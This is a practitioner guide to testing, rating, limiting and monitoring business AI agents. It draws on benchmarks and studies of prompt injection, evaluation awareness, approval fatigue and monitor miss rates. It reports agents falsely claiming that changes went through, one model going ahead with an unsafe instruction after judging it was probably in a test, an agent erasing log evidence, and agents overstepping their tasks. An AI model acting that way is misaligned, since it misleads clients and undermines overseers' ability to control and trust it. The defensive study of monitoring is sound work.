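For add-ons, the average unsafe rate was about 21% when the description showed the malicious steps and 62% when the steps were hidden in scripts. A provider that tests only add-ons of the first kind would seriously underestimate the risk.

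Hidden instructions in content did the least damage, but the agents often showed no sign of recognising them. Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for outcome safety on these tasks but below 25 for awareness. Li and colleagues argue that such safety is brittle. They may be right, but an agent could also ignore a hidden instruction without mentioning it, and the client would be just as safe.

Adding a security product didn't always help. One defence, Shield, reduced GLM-5's unsafe rate on hidden instructions from 9.4% to 5.0%, but GLM-5 also completed fewer legitimate tasks, down from 96.1% to 85.1%. Another defence, SecureClaw, lowered MiniMax-M2.5's overall score.

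AgentCanary's ranking has several weaknesses. The model that judges the results is also the top-ranked model, and Li and colleagues chose it after only a small internal trial. They measured variation between repeated runs for just two models, and for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5, the unsafe rate on malicious add-ons had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. The published percentages for add-ons fit a set of 51 tasks, not 110, so the results may cover fewer than half of the tasks. All twelve models now have newer successors or rivals. A provider will probably find the five categories and the three separate scores more useful than the ranking.

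### Ordinary requests in simulated business systems

Sadon and colleagues tested newer models on requests an employee might make. They work for Eon, which sells the simulation they used. Their agents worked in ten simulated products, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. In October, each of the 19 models attempted 41 tasks three times. Code flagged possible violations, and a person made the final decision.

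Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest violation rates, at 22% to 24%, and Kimi K3 had the highest, at 55%. These rates don't apply to normal office work, because nearly every task contained something designed to mislead the agent.

The most common violation was a false claim, usually that a change had gone through when the system had rejected it. In 10 of 57 runs of one task, the agent told a clinic that it had corrected a patient's allergy record when it hadn't. In another task, 16 of the 19 models relied on planted Slack messages rather than the ticket system's record.

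A single overall violation rate would be a poor basis for choosing a model for the support agent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both have a rate of 22%, but they broke the rules in different kinds of tasks. On refunds and orders, Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On confidential fields and planted documents, Opus 5.5 broke them in 3 of 36 runs and Astra in 12. Nova Pro had one of the lowest violation rates but completed its task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs, so it may have been safe mainly because it got little done.

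The grading rules also affected the results. Sadon and colleagues settled some disputed cases after seeing initial results, which raised Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. People read only the runs the code had flagged, so they would have missed any violation the code didn't recognise.

### What 100 clean runs can show

Suppose a tester gives the support agent 100 different refund requests and it never pays the wrong card. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be a few percent, with the agent having been lucky. If the agent fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

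(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

An agent that fails on more than about 3% of runs has less than a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. The rule of three approximates this threshold by dividing three by the number of runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

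At a company that makes 2,000 refunds a month, a 3% failure rate would mean 60 payments to the wrong card. The tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure in 100 runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7%.

### Why live use breaks the assumptions

The rule requires independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. Test runs of an agent are often not independent. If a tester runs each of ten tickets ten times, the agent may handle each ticket the same way every time. The 100 runs then provide little more information than ten, and ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

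The probability of failure won't stay constant either. The vendor may update the model, customers may start writing about a new product, and the agent's memory will fill with notes that weren't in the test. An attacker who finds a request that works will send it again, so a failure that normally affects one ticket in ten thousand could happen fifty times in an afternoon.

Sorting every run into success or failure also hides how serious each failure is. A refund that arrives a day late and a leaked customer database would each count as one failure. The tester may also miss some failures, especially if they check payments but not what the agent wrote to memory.

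Even if all the assumptions held, the limit would apply only to tasks like those in the test. For example, an agent's results on a hundred typed tickets in English are very weak evidence of how it will handle scanned invoices in Polish.

### Why the agencies call the methods immature

The six agencies warn that agent test results may change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect live conditions. They conclude that these problems can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

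AgentCanary's results support the warning about wording. Changing how the hidden instructions were presented, while keeping the same tasks and harmful aims, raised Qwen3.5-397B's unsafe rate from 0.6% to 24.9%. A tester who used only the milder presentation would have judged the model very safe.

A model's score also depends on the agent framework it runs in. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on OpenClaw and 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 did better on Hermes. Part of DeepSeek's drop came from Hermes' stricter permission checks, which left more of its tasks unfinished. A vendor's test of a model in one framework may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model will behave in the client's product.

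The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during a test. To do that, a model has to recognise the test, and many can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models records of tests and real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did best. Because the models were asked to tell the difference, the results don't show how often they think about it while working, or whether they act on it.

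The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been easier to handle safely. In one run, the model noted that it was probably in a simulation where it ought to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

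A model might also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences, so a provider can't correct for the effect by assuming that live results will be worse. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

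A provider can make the copy harder to recognize as a test by using realistic names and data and keeping the word "test" out of accounts and file paths. It can also compare the agent's results in the copy with its results on similar tasks in the live trial. If they differ greatly, the provider has reason to trust the earlier tests less, whatever the cause.

### Why testing is still worthwhile

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If the agent sends one customer's invoice to another in the test copy, the client knows that this can happen and can fix the cause without knowing exactly how often it happens.

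Tests also work well for checking safeguards outside the model. If the refund service can pay only the card that made the original payment, that limit applies whether or not the model suspects a test. A few attempts to refund a different card can show whether the limit works, which is far easier than measuring how often a model follows a rule. Even an unrealistic set of tasks can reveal that an agent's behavior has become much worse if the client repeats it after an update.

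The main danger of testing is that a client will give an agent more access because it passed its tests. That would be worse than not testing if the client would otherwise have kept the access narrow. But an untested agent will also make mistakes, and customers will be the first to find them. Testing seems clearly worthwhile as long as the client still limits an agent's access after it passes.

### Reporting a result without overstating it

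When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A test report on an agent should answer similar questions. The table gives an example for the support agent.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The set-up | Model version, framework, instructions, tools, permissions and filters, with the test dates |
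| The amount of testing | 100 runs, made up of 25 different tickets with four runs each |
| The result | No refunds to the wrong card; two false claims that a refund had gone through |
| The uncertainty | Wrong-card rate of up to 3% if all runs were independent, or 11% if repeats of a ticket always turn out alike |
| How the tester looked for failures | Compared refund records, sent mail and memory with the correct answers after every run |
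| What the test left out | Scanned documents, other languages and attacks lasting more than a day |
| When the result expires | At the next change of model, tool, permission or instructions, or after three months |

The report should separately list runs in which the agent gave no answer. Leaving them out can make an agent that gives up on difficult tasks look better than it is, and counting them as safe would inflate its results even more.

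Many directors will read only the summary, so it should put the result and its limits in the same sentence. "The agent passed its security test" could mislead them. It would be better to write, "The agent paid no refunds to the wrong card in 100 test runs, but its true error rate could still be several percent, and the test did not cover scanned documents." If the client wants to show the result to an insurer or a customer, the provider should ask the client to quote the whole sentence.

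## Rating the risks and deciding what each agent may do

Once the provider has found and tested a client's AI agents, the client has to decide what each one may do. Rating each action separately helps, because the same agent may be able to take both harmless and dangerous actions. If a coding agent can edit a draft file and also delete a live database, the client can't tell from an overall rating of "medium" which permission to remove.

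### Three measures for each action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They don't supply a scale or explain how to combine the three, so the provider has to agree both with the client. A simple scale might look like this:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Low: under £1,000 and no personal data | Medium: up to £50,000, or personal data about a few people | High: anything more serious |
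| Likelihood | Unlikely: a tested safeguard outside the model would have to fail | Possible: only the model's judgment or a person's attention prevents it | Likely: tests or past incidents suggest it will happen within a year |
| Reversibility | Full: the client can undo everything within an hour | Partial: undoing it takes longer or leaves some effects | None |

The assessor should base the impact rating on the most damage an agent could do before someone stopped it. One wrong password reset inconveniences one employee, but an agent that can reset every password in a minute could lock out the whole company. Limiting the agent to five resets an hour would therefore lower the impact. The assessor should also rate combined access separately, such as when an agent can both read private mail and write to strangers.

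Many companies score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Because the scores are only rankings, the product is less precise than it looks. A very unlikely disaster (5 × 1) gets the same result as a trivial error that happens every week (1 × 5).

Fixed rules are safer. If an action has high impact and nobody can reverse it, the agent shouldn't be able to take it alone, however unlikely a mistake seems. If the impact is low and the client can fully reverse the action, the agent can go ahead as long as the client keeps a record of it. For everything in between, the client has to weigh the likelihood of a mistake against the cost of a safeguard.

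### Why likelihood is the weakest measure

An assessor can work out most of the impact from the agent's permissions and test reversibility by restoring a backup. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it also depends on what text the agent will receive, how hard attackers will try and which model version will be running next month. Incident collections don't show how many agents ran without trouble, and vendors' attack figures vary greatly with the attacker's skill.

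A band recorded with the evidence for it and what nobody has tested is better than a figure such as "4% a year", which would hide these details. For a helpdesk agent, the entry might read "Possible or likely. The agent made no wrong resets in 100 test runs. It has not been tested against someone impersonating an employee." The entry gives two bands because 100 runs without an error can't rule out an error rate of 0.1%, which at 20 resets a day would mean about five wrong resets in a working year.

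If there is no evidence for the likelihood, the assessor should record it as "unknown" and treat a high-impact action as likely. The assessor can then check whether moving the likelihood up or down one band would change the decision. If it would, the client has a good reason to pay for more testing. Otherwise, the assessor can leave the estimate as it is.

### A company with three agents

Suppose a lettings company has 120 staff and a website where tenants pay their rent. Its mail assistant reads mail and shared files, answers messages and tidies inboxes. Its helpdesk agent resets staff passwords. Its coding agent maintains the website and can deploy changes to the live system.

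The table gives each rating in the order impact, likelihood, reversibility. The company and the ratings are invented.

| Action | Access before | Rating before | Access after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant sends information outside the company | Reads all 120 mailboxes and can write to anyone | High, possible, none | Reads only the user's own mailbox and saves drafts for the user to send | Medium, possible, none |
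| Mail assistant deletes messages | Deletes them permanently | Medium, possible, none | Moves them to a folder that keeps them for 90 days | Low, possible, full |
| Helpdesk agent resets an employee's password | Sends a new password to any address the requester gives | Medium, likely, partial | Can only start the standard reset service, which texts a link to the phone number on record | Medium, unlikely, partial |
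| Helpdesk agent resets an administrator's password | Same as for other staff | High, likely, none | No permission; the IT manager does it | Removed |
| Coding agent edits code in its test copy | Edits freely | Low, likely, full | No change | Low, likely, full |
| Coding agent deploys to the live website | Deploys alone with a permanent key | High, possible, partial | A developer approves each release, the agent gets a one-hour credential, and a few tenants receive the change first | Medium, possible, partial |
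| Coding agent deletes live tenant data | Its key also opens the database and the backups | High, possible, none | No database access; hourly backups in a separate account | Medium, possible, partial |

Three actions were both high-impact and irreversible, so they had to change whatever their likelihood. Under the new limits, a single message from the mail assistant could reveal the contents of one mailbox rather than 120. Sending a message still can't be undone, and the likelihood stays at "possible" because only the user can catch a bad draft before it goes to a stranger.

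The helpdesk agent's likelihood rating falls more because ordinary software now controls where the reset link goes. A persuasive impostor can still fool the model, but the link goes to the real employee's phone.

Even without database access, the coding agent could still cause data loss if a developer approves the release of code it wrote that deletes records. The separate backups limit the loss to about an hour of changes. The company doesn't restrict the agent's edits in the test copy, because mistakes there are frequent but harmless.

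### Ways to limit an agent and what they cost

Removing an agent is the surest way to remove its risk. The agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. In this example, staff could use the standard reset service directly, so the helpdesk agent may not be worth keeping unless it also handles other requests. Somebody has to find out what else the agent does well before switching it off, because those benefits will be lost.

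A milder choice is to make the agent read-only. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, describes a "read-first" agent that can search, compare and draft but can't write to the company's systems. Staff then have to carry out the work themselves, which may remove much of the benefit. Data can also still leak through some of the routes described earlier, such as web searches and links.

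Narrower permissions preserve more of the agent's usefulness. One method is to give the agent only the rights of the person making the request, as with the mail assistant after the change. But an agent working for a director can still open everything the director can. Goel points out that detailed permission rules take work to write, and that mistakes in them can break the agent or leave a security gap.

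Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them and letting them expire when the job ends. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also suggests having an intermediary program add the credential to each request, so that the agent never receives it. Neither measure prevents a mistake while the credential is valid, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. The client also has to maintain the system that issues the credentials, and a deployment that runs longer than expected may stop halfway when its credential expires.

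The client can also isolate the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Turner reports that the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox and defines four levels of network restriction. These range from letting the agent contact anything to giving it no outside connection and having it use a model on the client's own machines. The lettings company's coding agent needs to download software packages, so a list of permitted sites would probably suit it better than full disconnection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

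Approval steps let the agent keep its access but require a person to approve certain actions first. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy could delete it without requesting approval. The lettings company should therefore have its deployment system refuse any release that a developer hasn't approved. As with Replit's code freeze, an instruction to the agent would not prevent it from going ahead without approval.

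The agencies' examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. They suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. A second agent adds little delay, but it may make the same mistake as the first if both run on the same model.

Approval takes staff time every day, and it works only if the staff are attentive. It makes sense to apply the other limits first and use approval for actions that are still serious with those limits in place.

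### How much approval the client can afford

The time needed for approval is easy to calculate:

hours per day = actions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose the three agents together take 600 actions a day and a proper review of each action takes two minutes. If the company reviews 5% of them, such as releases, new software packages and changes to server settings, that is 30 reviews and one hour of work a day. If reviewing routine commands as well raises the share to 40%, that is 240 reviews and eight hours, or one employee's full working day. At £30 an hour and 220 working days a year, the annual cost rises from £6,600 to £52,800.

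These sums leave out the time staff spend checking the mail assistant's drafts, which is part of answering their own mail. They also leave out the time releases spend waiting for approval. If only one developer can approve a release, one that is ready at six in the evening may sit until nine the next morning, so the company needs a deputy who can also approve releases.

The client can reduce the number of reviews without giving up oversight. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists choices in designing an approval step, including what the person approves, how finely the system divides the work and what information the person sees. For example, if a coding agent runs 200 commands to prepare a release, a developer can review the finished change once instead of approving each command. The commands still need limits, because some could do damage before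 that review.

### How carefully people review requests

People tend to spend far less than two minutes on these decisions. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people with no professional software background approved or refused every action of a simulated personal assistant. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, the lettings company's 240 reviews would take about half an hour. If the company finds from its records that staff are working that fast, the reviews probably provide little protection.

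Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved those 40% of the time. One was a phone call to an airport to confirm a flight, which most people would consider harmless and 88% approved. Without that call, the approval rate is about 32%. About a third of participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work file, and the same share let it read private messages. No real accounts were at risk, so people might be more careful with their own.

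Yan also tested two alternatives. In one group of 44, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them. The third group, of 35, set a rule in advance for each type of action: "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two times in three. Yan assigned some of this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain. Still, if a client already knows that an agent should never do something, it seems better to block the action than to ask someone about it.

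Professionals don't necessarily do better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less reason to worry about damage. The decline over a session is probably the most useful finding for a client, because it suggests that adding approvals for minor actions makes people worse at spotting the serious ones.

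Surveys suggest a less serious problem, as expected when people report on their own diligence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

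Choosing the most conscientious developers as reviewers may not solve this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

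The content of an approval request seems to affect how well people review it. In the same survey, developers who inspected a side-by-side view of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the user's files. The lettings company's developer should see "this will delete 4,112 tenant records; the last backup is 40 minutes old" instead of a line of code.

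Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach, but they are at least reading the plans.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse requests. Koch and Wellbrock say that a company must give reviewers time, criteria, evidence, training and authority, or they are "formally responsible but practically powerless". A developer who reviews requests will soon stop holding up releases if their manager complains about every delay. To check how well its reviews work, the company can tell staff that it will occasionally insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests, then count how many the reviewers catch.

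An automated check can handle some of the approval requests. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17%. In these misses, it often detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic doesn't consider the check a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The lettings company could use it for the coding agent's routine commands and keep a fixed list of actions, including every live release, that always need a developer's approval.

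### Whether to go beyond low-risk tasks

The agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The best argument for this is that the other protections are hard to rely on. Nobody can estimate likelihood well, and people approve a large share of the requests they should refuse. Agents have also gone far beyond their tasks. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) mentions several recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent doing research hacked an Australian national healthcare database. A client that keeps valuable systems out of an agent's reach doesn't have to trust the model or the reviewer. The agencies accept that this sacrifices some efficiency, and ask organisations to put resilience and reversibility first until security practices and standards mature.

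The advice is difficult to apply because the agencies don't define "low-risk". Taken literally, it would rule out the mail assistant, since almost any company mailbox contains personal data. It would probably rule out the helpdesk agent too, and restrict the coding agent to test systems. But the same guidance explains how to approve high-impact actions and issue credentials for them, and an organisation that followed the advice strictly would seldom need to do either.

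Two of the six agencies have since treated low-risk work more as a starting point. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to begin there "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May the NCSC told organisations to start small and said benefits were most likely in repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. On 20 August, the NCSC published interim advice, mainly for organisations giving agents significant autonomy. Turner reports that it asks them to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, then choose controls to match. ICAEW, the accountancy body, notes that the advice is also meant for small and medium organisations. None of this advice encourages wide use, and for higher-risk uses the NCSC wants human oversight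 as well as controls that software enforces.

Koch and Wellbrock argue for wider but controlled use of agents in a June 2026 paper. They say smaller companies are short of staff and lose much of their time moving information between systems that don't work together. Agents can do that work without full autonomy. On a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (almost no human involvement), they recommend levels 2 to 4. At level 2 the AI prepares decisions, at level 3 an agent acts with human approval, and at level 4 it handles standard cases alone and refers the rest to a person.

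In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, an agent compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, then prepares the payment. It can't release a payment above a set threshold or change a supplier's details. Koch and Wellbrock advise against starting with employment decisions, high-value payments without approval, legal commitments or safety-critical machinery. They would increase autonomy only as controls become stronger. Under these rules, the lettings company could probably keep all three of its agents with the access shown in the "after" column.

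The framework has less evidence behind it than its detail might suggest. Koch and Wellbrock did no field study and say that others still need to validate it. They cite an OECD survey in which 65% of smaller companies using generative AI reported better employee performance, but the survey wasn't specifically about agents, and the companies judged the improvement themselves.

Anthropic reports that one of its customers, Garner Health, made automated checking the default for all 550 employees. Among business customers, developers who use the feature submit about 25% more code changes. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those with automated checks and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These figures suggest that wider use can work, but Anthropic sells the product and chose the examples. Users also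 chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Supporters of wider use also argue that refusing to provide agents drives staff to unsanctioned ones, which nobody has limited. This is plausible, but the surveys that find unsanctioned agents are common don't compare companies that refuse agents with companies that allow them. Koch and Wellbrock say only that employees who fear replacement or surveillance may create "shadow practices", which is a different cause. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks turned off. This shows that people will avoid a nuisance in a tool they are allowed to use, but not that they would defy a ban. A provider can look for better evidence by checking whether unsanctioned agents are more common in those of its client's departments whose requests IT has refused.

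The agencies have the stronger case on actions that are both high-impact and irreversible, and Koch and Wellbrock come close to conceding this in their own list of exclusions. For less serious actions, controlled use seems defensible if the limits don't depend on the model's judgment, someone maintains them, and the client knows that it is departing from the agencies' advice. A company of 120 people with no one to review permissions or test backups should keep to low-risk tasks, even if the framework is well designed.

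### What the client report should contain

The report should let a director see what the assessor found, what the company has decided, who will act and by when. It should also state which risks remain and who has accepted them. The table shows three entries for the lettings company. A real report would give names as well as job titles.

| Finding | Decision | Owner and date | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
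| The mail assistant can read all 120 mailboxes and write to anyone | Limit it to the user's own mailbox and to drafts | Head of operations, 18 December 2026 | An employee may send a draft containing a tenant's bank details to a stranger, and nobody could get them back. Accepted by the managing director until 31 March 2027 |
| The helpdesk agent can reset administrators' passwords | Remove the permission; use the standard reset service for other staff | IT manager, 9 December 2026 | An impostor who has an employee's phone could still take over that account. Accepted by the head of operations until 30 June 2027 |
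| The coding agent's permanent key opens the live database and its backups | Withdraw the key, move the backups and require approval for releases | Head of software, 11 December 2026; test of restoring a backup by 18 December | An approved release could delete up to an hour of tenant records. Accepted by the managing director until 31 March 2027 |

The report should give the evidence for each finding, including the relevant setting or test result and the date the assessor checked it. It should also give the risk ratings before and after controls, with the reasons for each likelihood band. If the company adds approval steps, the report should state how many reviews a day the company expects and who will be given time to do them. Otherwise the approvals will fall to whoever is available.

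Koch and Wellbrock recommend a one-page charter for each agent. The charter overlaps with the agent's record but adds the users, forbidden actions, measures of success and shutdown procedure. The report should list each forbidden action and how software enforces it. If a prohibition exists only in the agent's instructions, the report should list that as a weakness.

Whoever accepts a remaining risk for the client should have the authority to spend as much as that risk could cost. If the client rejects a recommendation, the provider should record the recommendation, the client's reason and the name of the person who decided. It is best to describe the risk in plain language, because a director may approve a "residual medium risk" without thinking about it but will probably ask questions if told that a tenant's bank details could go to a stranger.

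Every risk acceptance needs an end date, and a change to the agent's model, tools or permissions should end it early. If nobody renews the acceptance, the agent should lose the permission it covers, because otherwise the date has no effect.

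## Monitoring agents and responding to an incident

The limits a client sets on an AI agent will sometimes fail. Someone then has to notice the failure, stop the agent and find out what it did, and ordinary security logs are little help with any of these tasks.

### Why ordinary logs are hard to judge

Suppose the support agent described earlier looks up a customer's record and sends an email a minute later. The database log shows a permitted query from a valid account, and the mail log shows a permitted message. The entries look much the same whether the agent answered the customer or sent her details to a stranger.

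Security software on laptops and servers has a similar gap. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an account of Uber's monitoring system, points out that such software detects an agent writing a file but not the request that led to it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a ticket, and the agent reads login keys and contacts an outside website. Either action could be legitimate in another task, and only the request shows that they don't belong in this one.

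Unusual behaviour in an agent is hard for monitoring tools to detect because the agent's normal behaviour varies. An alert sensitive enough to catch a strange action may also go off when the agent finds a new way to do its job.

The records are also very large. Uber's system processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. If those sessions average 28.5 tool calls, as tasks in the team's benchmark do, an analyst would face about 285,000 calls a day. Some relevant activity also happens outside the client's systems. If an agent sends a contract to an outside service for conversion, the client's log may show that the file went out and came back, but not what the service did with it.

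### One wrong payment by several agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a wrong payment caused by a chain of small decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents. They don't give details, so suppose an invoice for £8,400 arrives. The planning agent divides up the work. The retrieval agent looks up the supplier, finds two with almost the same name, and passes the wrong one's bank details to the execution agent, which pays the money into that account.

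The planning agent's log shows a sensible division of work, the retrieval agent's log shows a successful lookup, and the execution agent's log shows a payment within its limit. An investigator who reads the logs separately may find nothing wrong. The investigator can see the two matching names only if the client kept the content that the lookup returned.

The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. If every entry from invoice to payment also has the same case number, the investigator can trace the payment back to the lookup in minutes. That still wouldn't establish who was responsible, because the planning agent never requested a check on the supplier and the payment service accepted the details without one.

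### What to record for each action

The table shows a useful entry for the execution agent's payment. Each entry also needs a time and the case number.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Planning agent, acting on an invoice sent to the accounts mailbox |
| Agent and version | Execution agent; model version; instructions dated 2 November |
| Content read | The invoice and the supplier details it received |
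| Tool called | Payment service, with the amount and account number |
| Permission used | Payments up to £10,000, under the agent's own account |
| Result | Payment accepted, with the bank's reference number |
| Approval | None required below £10,000 |

If a person approved the action, the log entry should include what that person saw on the screen. The entry should identify the access token without containing it, since anyone who can read the log could otherwise use the token.

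Investigators need documentation of the system and information about its tools as well as activity logs, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The system and its tools change over time, so the client should keep dated copies of instructions and settings. Some of the evidence may be on a vendor's computers, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes, so the client will need a contract that lets it obtain those records.

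Full records contain customers' details and staff's private questions. Uber removes passwords and keys where it can, lets only security staff read the records and keeps them for 13 months. Keeping records for a long time helps with incidents that go unnoticed for months, but a small client may not be able to justify or afford it. Such a client could keep the full text for a few months and the shorter fields for a year.

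Agents must not be able to alter the log, because they could erase evidence, as the patching agent described earlier did. An agent that writes its own entries may also record a success that never happened. Agents in the Eon tests often claimed such successes in their replies. The software around the agent and the systems that receive its requests should write the entries instead, and send them to a store that the agent's account can't change. The agencies also suggest that several independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs.

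### How well monitoring detects harm

Companies have published very little about how often monitoring catches harmful agent actions in daily business. Uber's account is the most detailed. Its system reconstructs each session of the coding agents on staff laptops, including the request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. One model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones. After more than ten months, the system covered over 7,200 computers.

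The alerts that reached Uber's analysts were 34% real problems, 17% real detections of harmless activity (mostly by the company's own security testers), and 49% false alarms. Li and colleagues don't report how many harmful sessions the system missed in live use. Estimating that number would require checking a sample of the sessions that raised no alert.

They did measure misses in a benchmark of 302 tasks. The system caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks, while three rival detectors caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The same team built the system and the benchmark. They used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date, so a current system might catch more.

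Alerts can also come too late. Uber's system found hundreds of passwords and keys that staff had accidentally shared outside the company, but many of these secrets were already outside by the time anyone saw the alert. Uber then added a simple check that blocks such secrets before the request goes to the agent. Of the 212 suspected secrets it flagged, 206 were real.

Anthropic comes closest to reporting both rates from real work, though only from its own employees' work. The automatic check in its coding agent missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Suppose a client's agents take 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor with those rates would catch about eight and raise about 40 false alarms, so only about one alert in six would be real. Staff who investigate five false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss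 every alert.

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many from deliberate internal tests, and none triggered the most serious kind. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the result provides little evidence about harm that both they and the monitor missed.

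*Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a smaller trial in a working business system. Over 11 days and 30,204 calls, a new monitor flagged 157 cases that the existing rules had let through. It also wrongly blocked four. The monitor's developer reviewed a sample of the 157 and judged them to be real, but did so alone and knowing what the monitor had decided, so an independent reviewer might have disagreed.

A laboratory test suggests that one reason monitors miss unauthorised actions is that users don't spell out what the agent may change. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic approval checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. For each task, an answer key set out what the agent was allowed to change, with limits such as owner, project or environment. The checks let through 54% to 93% of actions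 that affected anything outside those limits, and blocked 10% to 37% of permitted ones. In one case, the user asked an agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent chose another user's.

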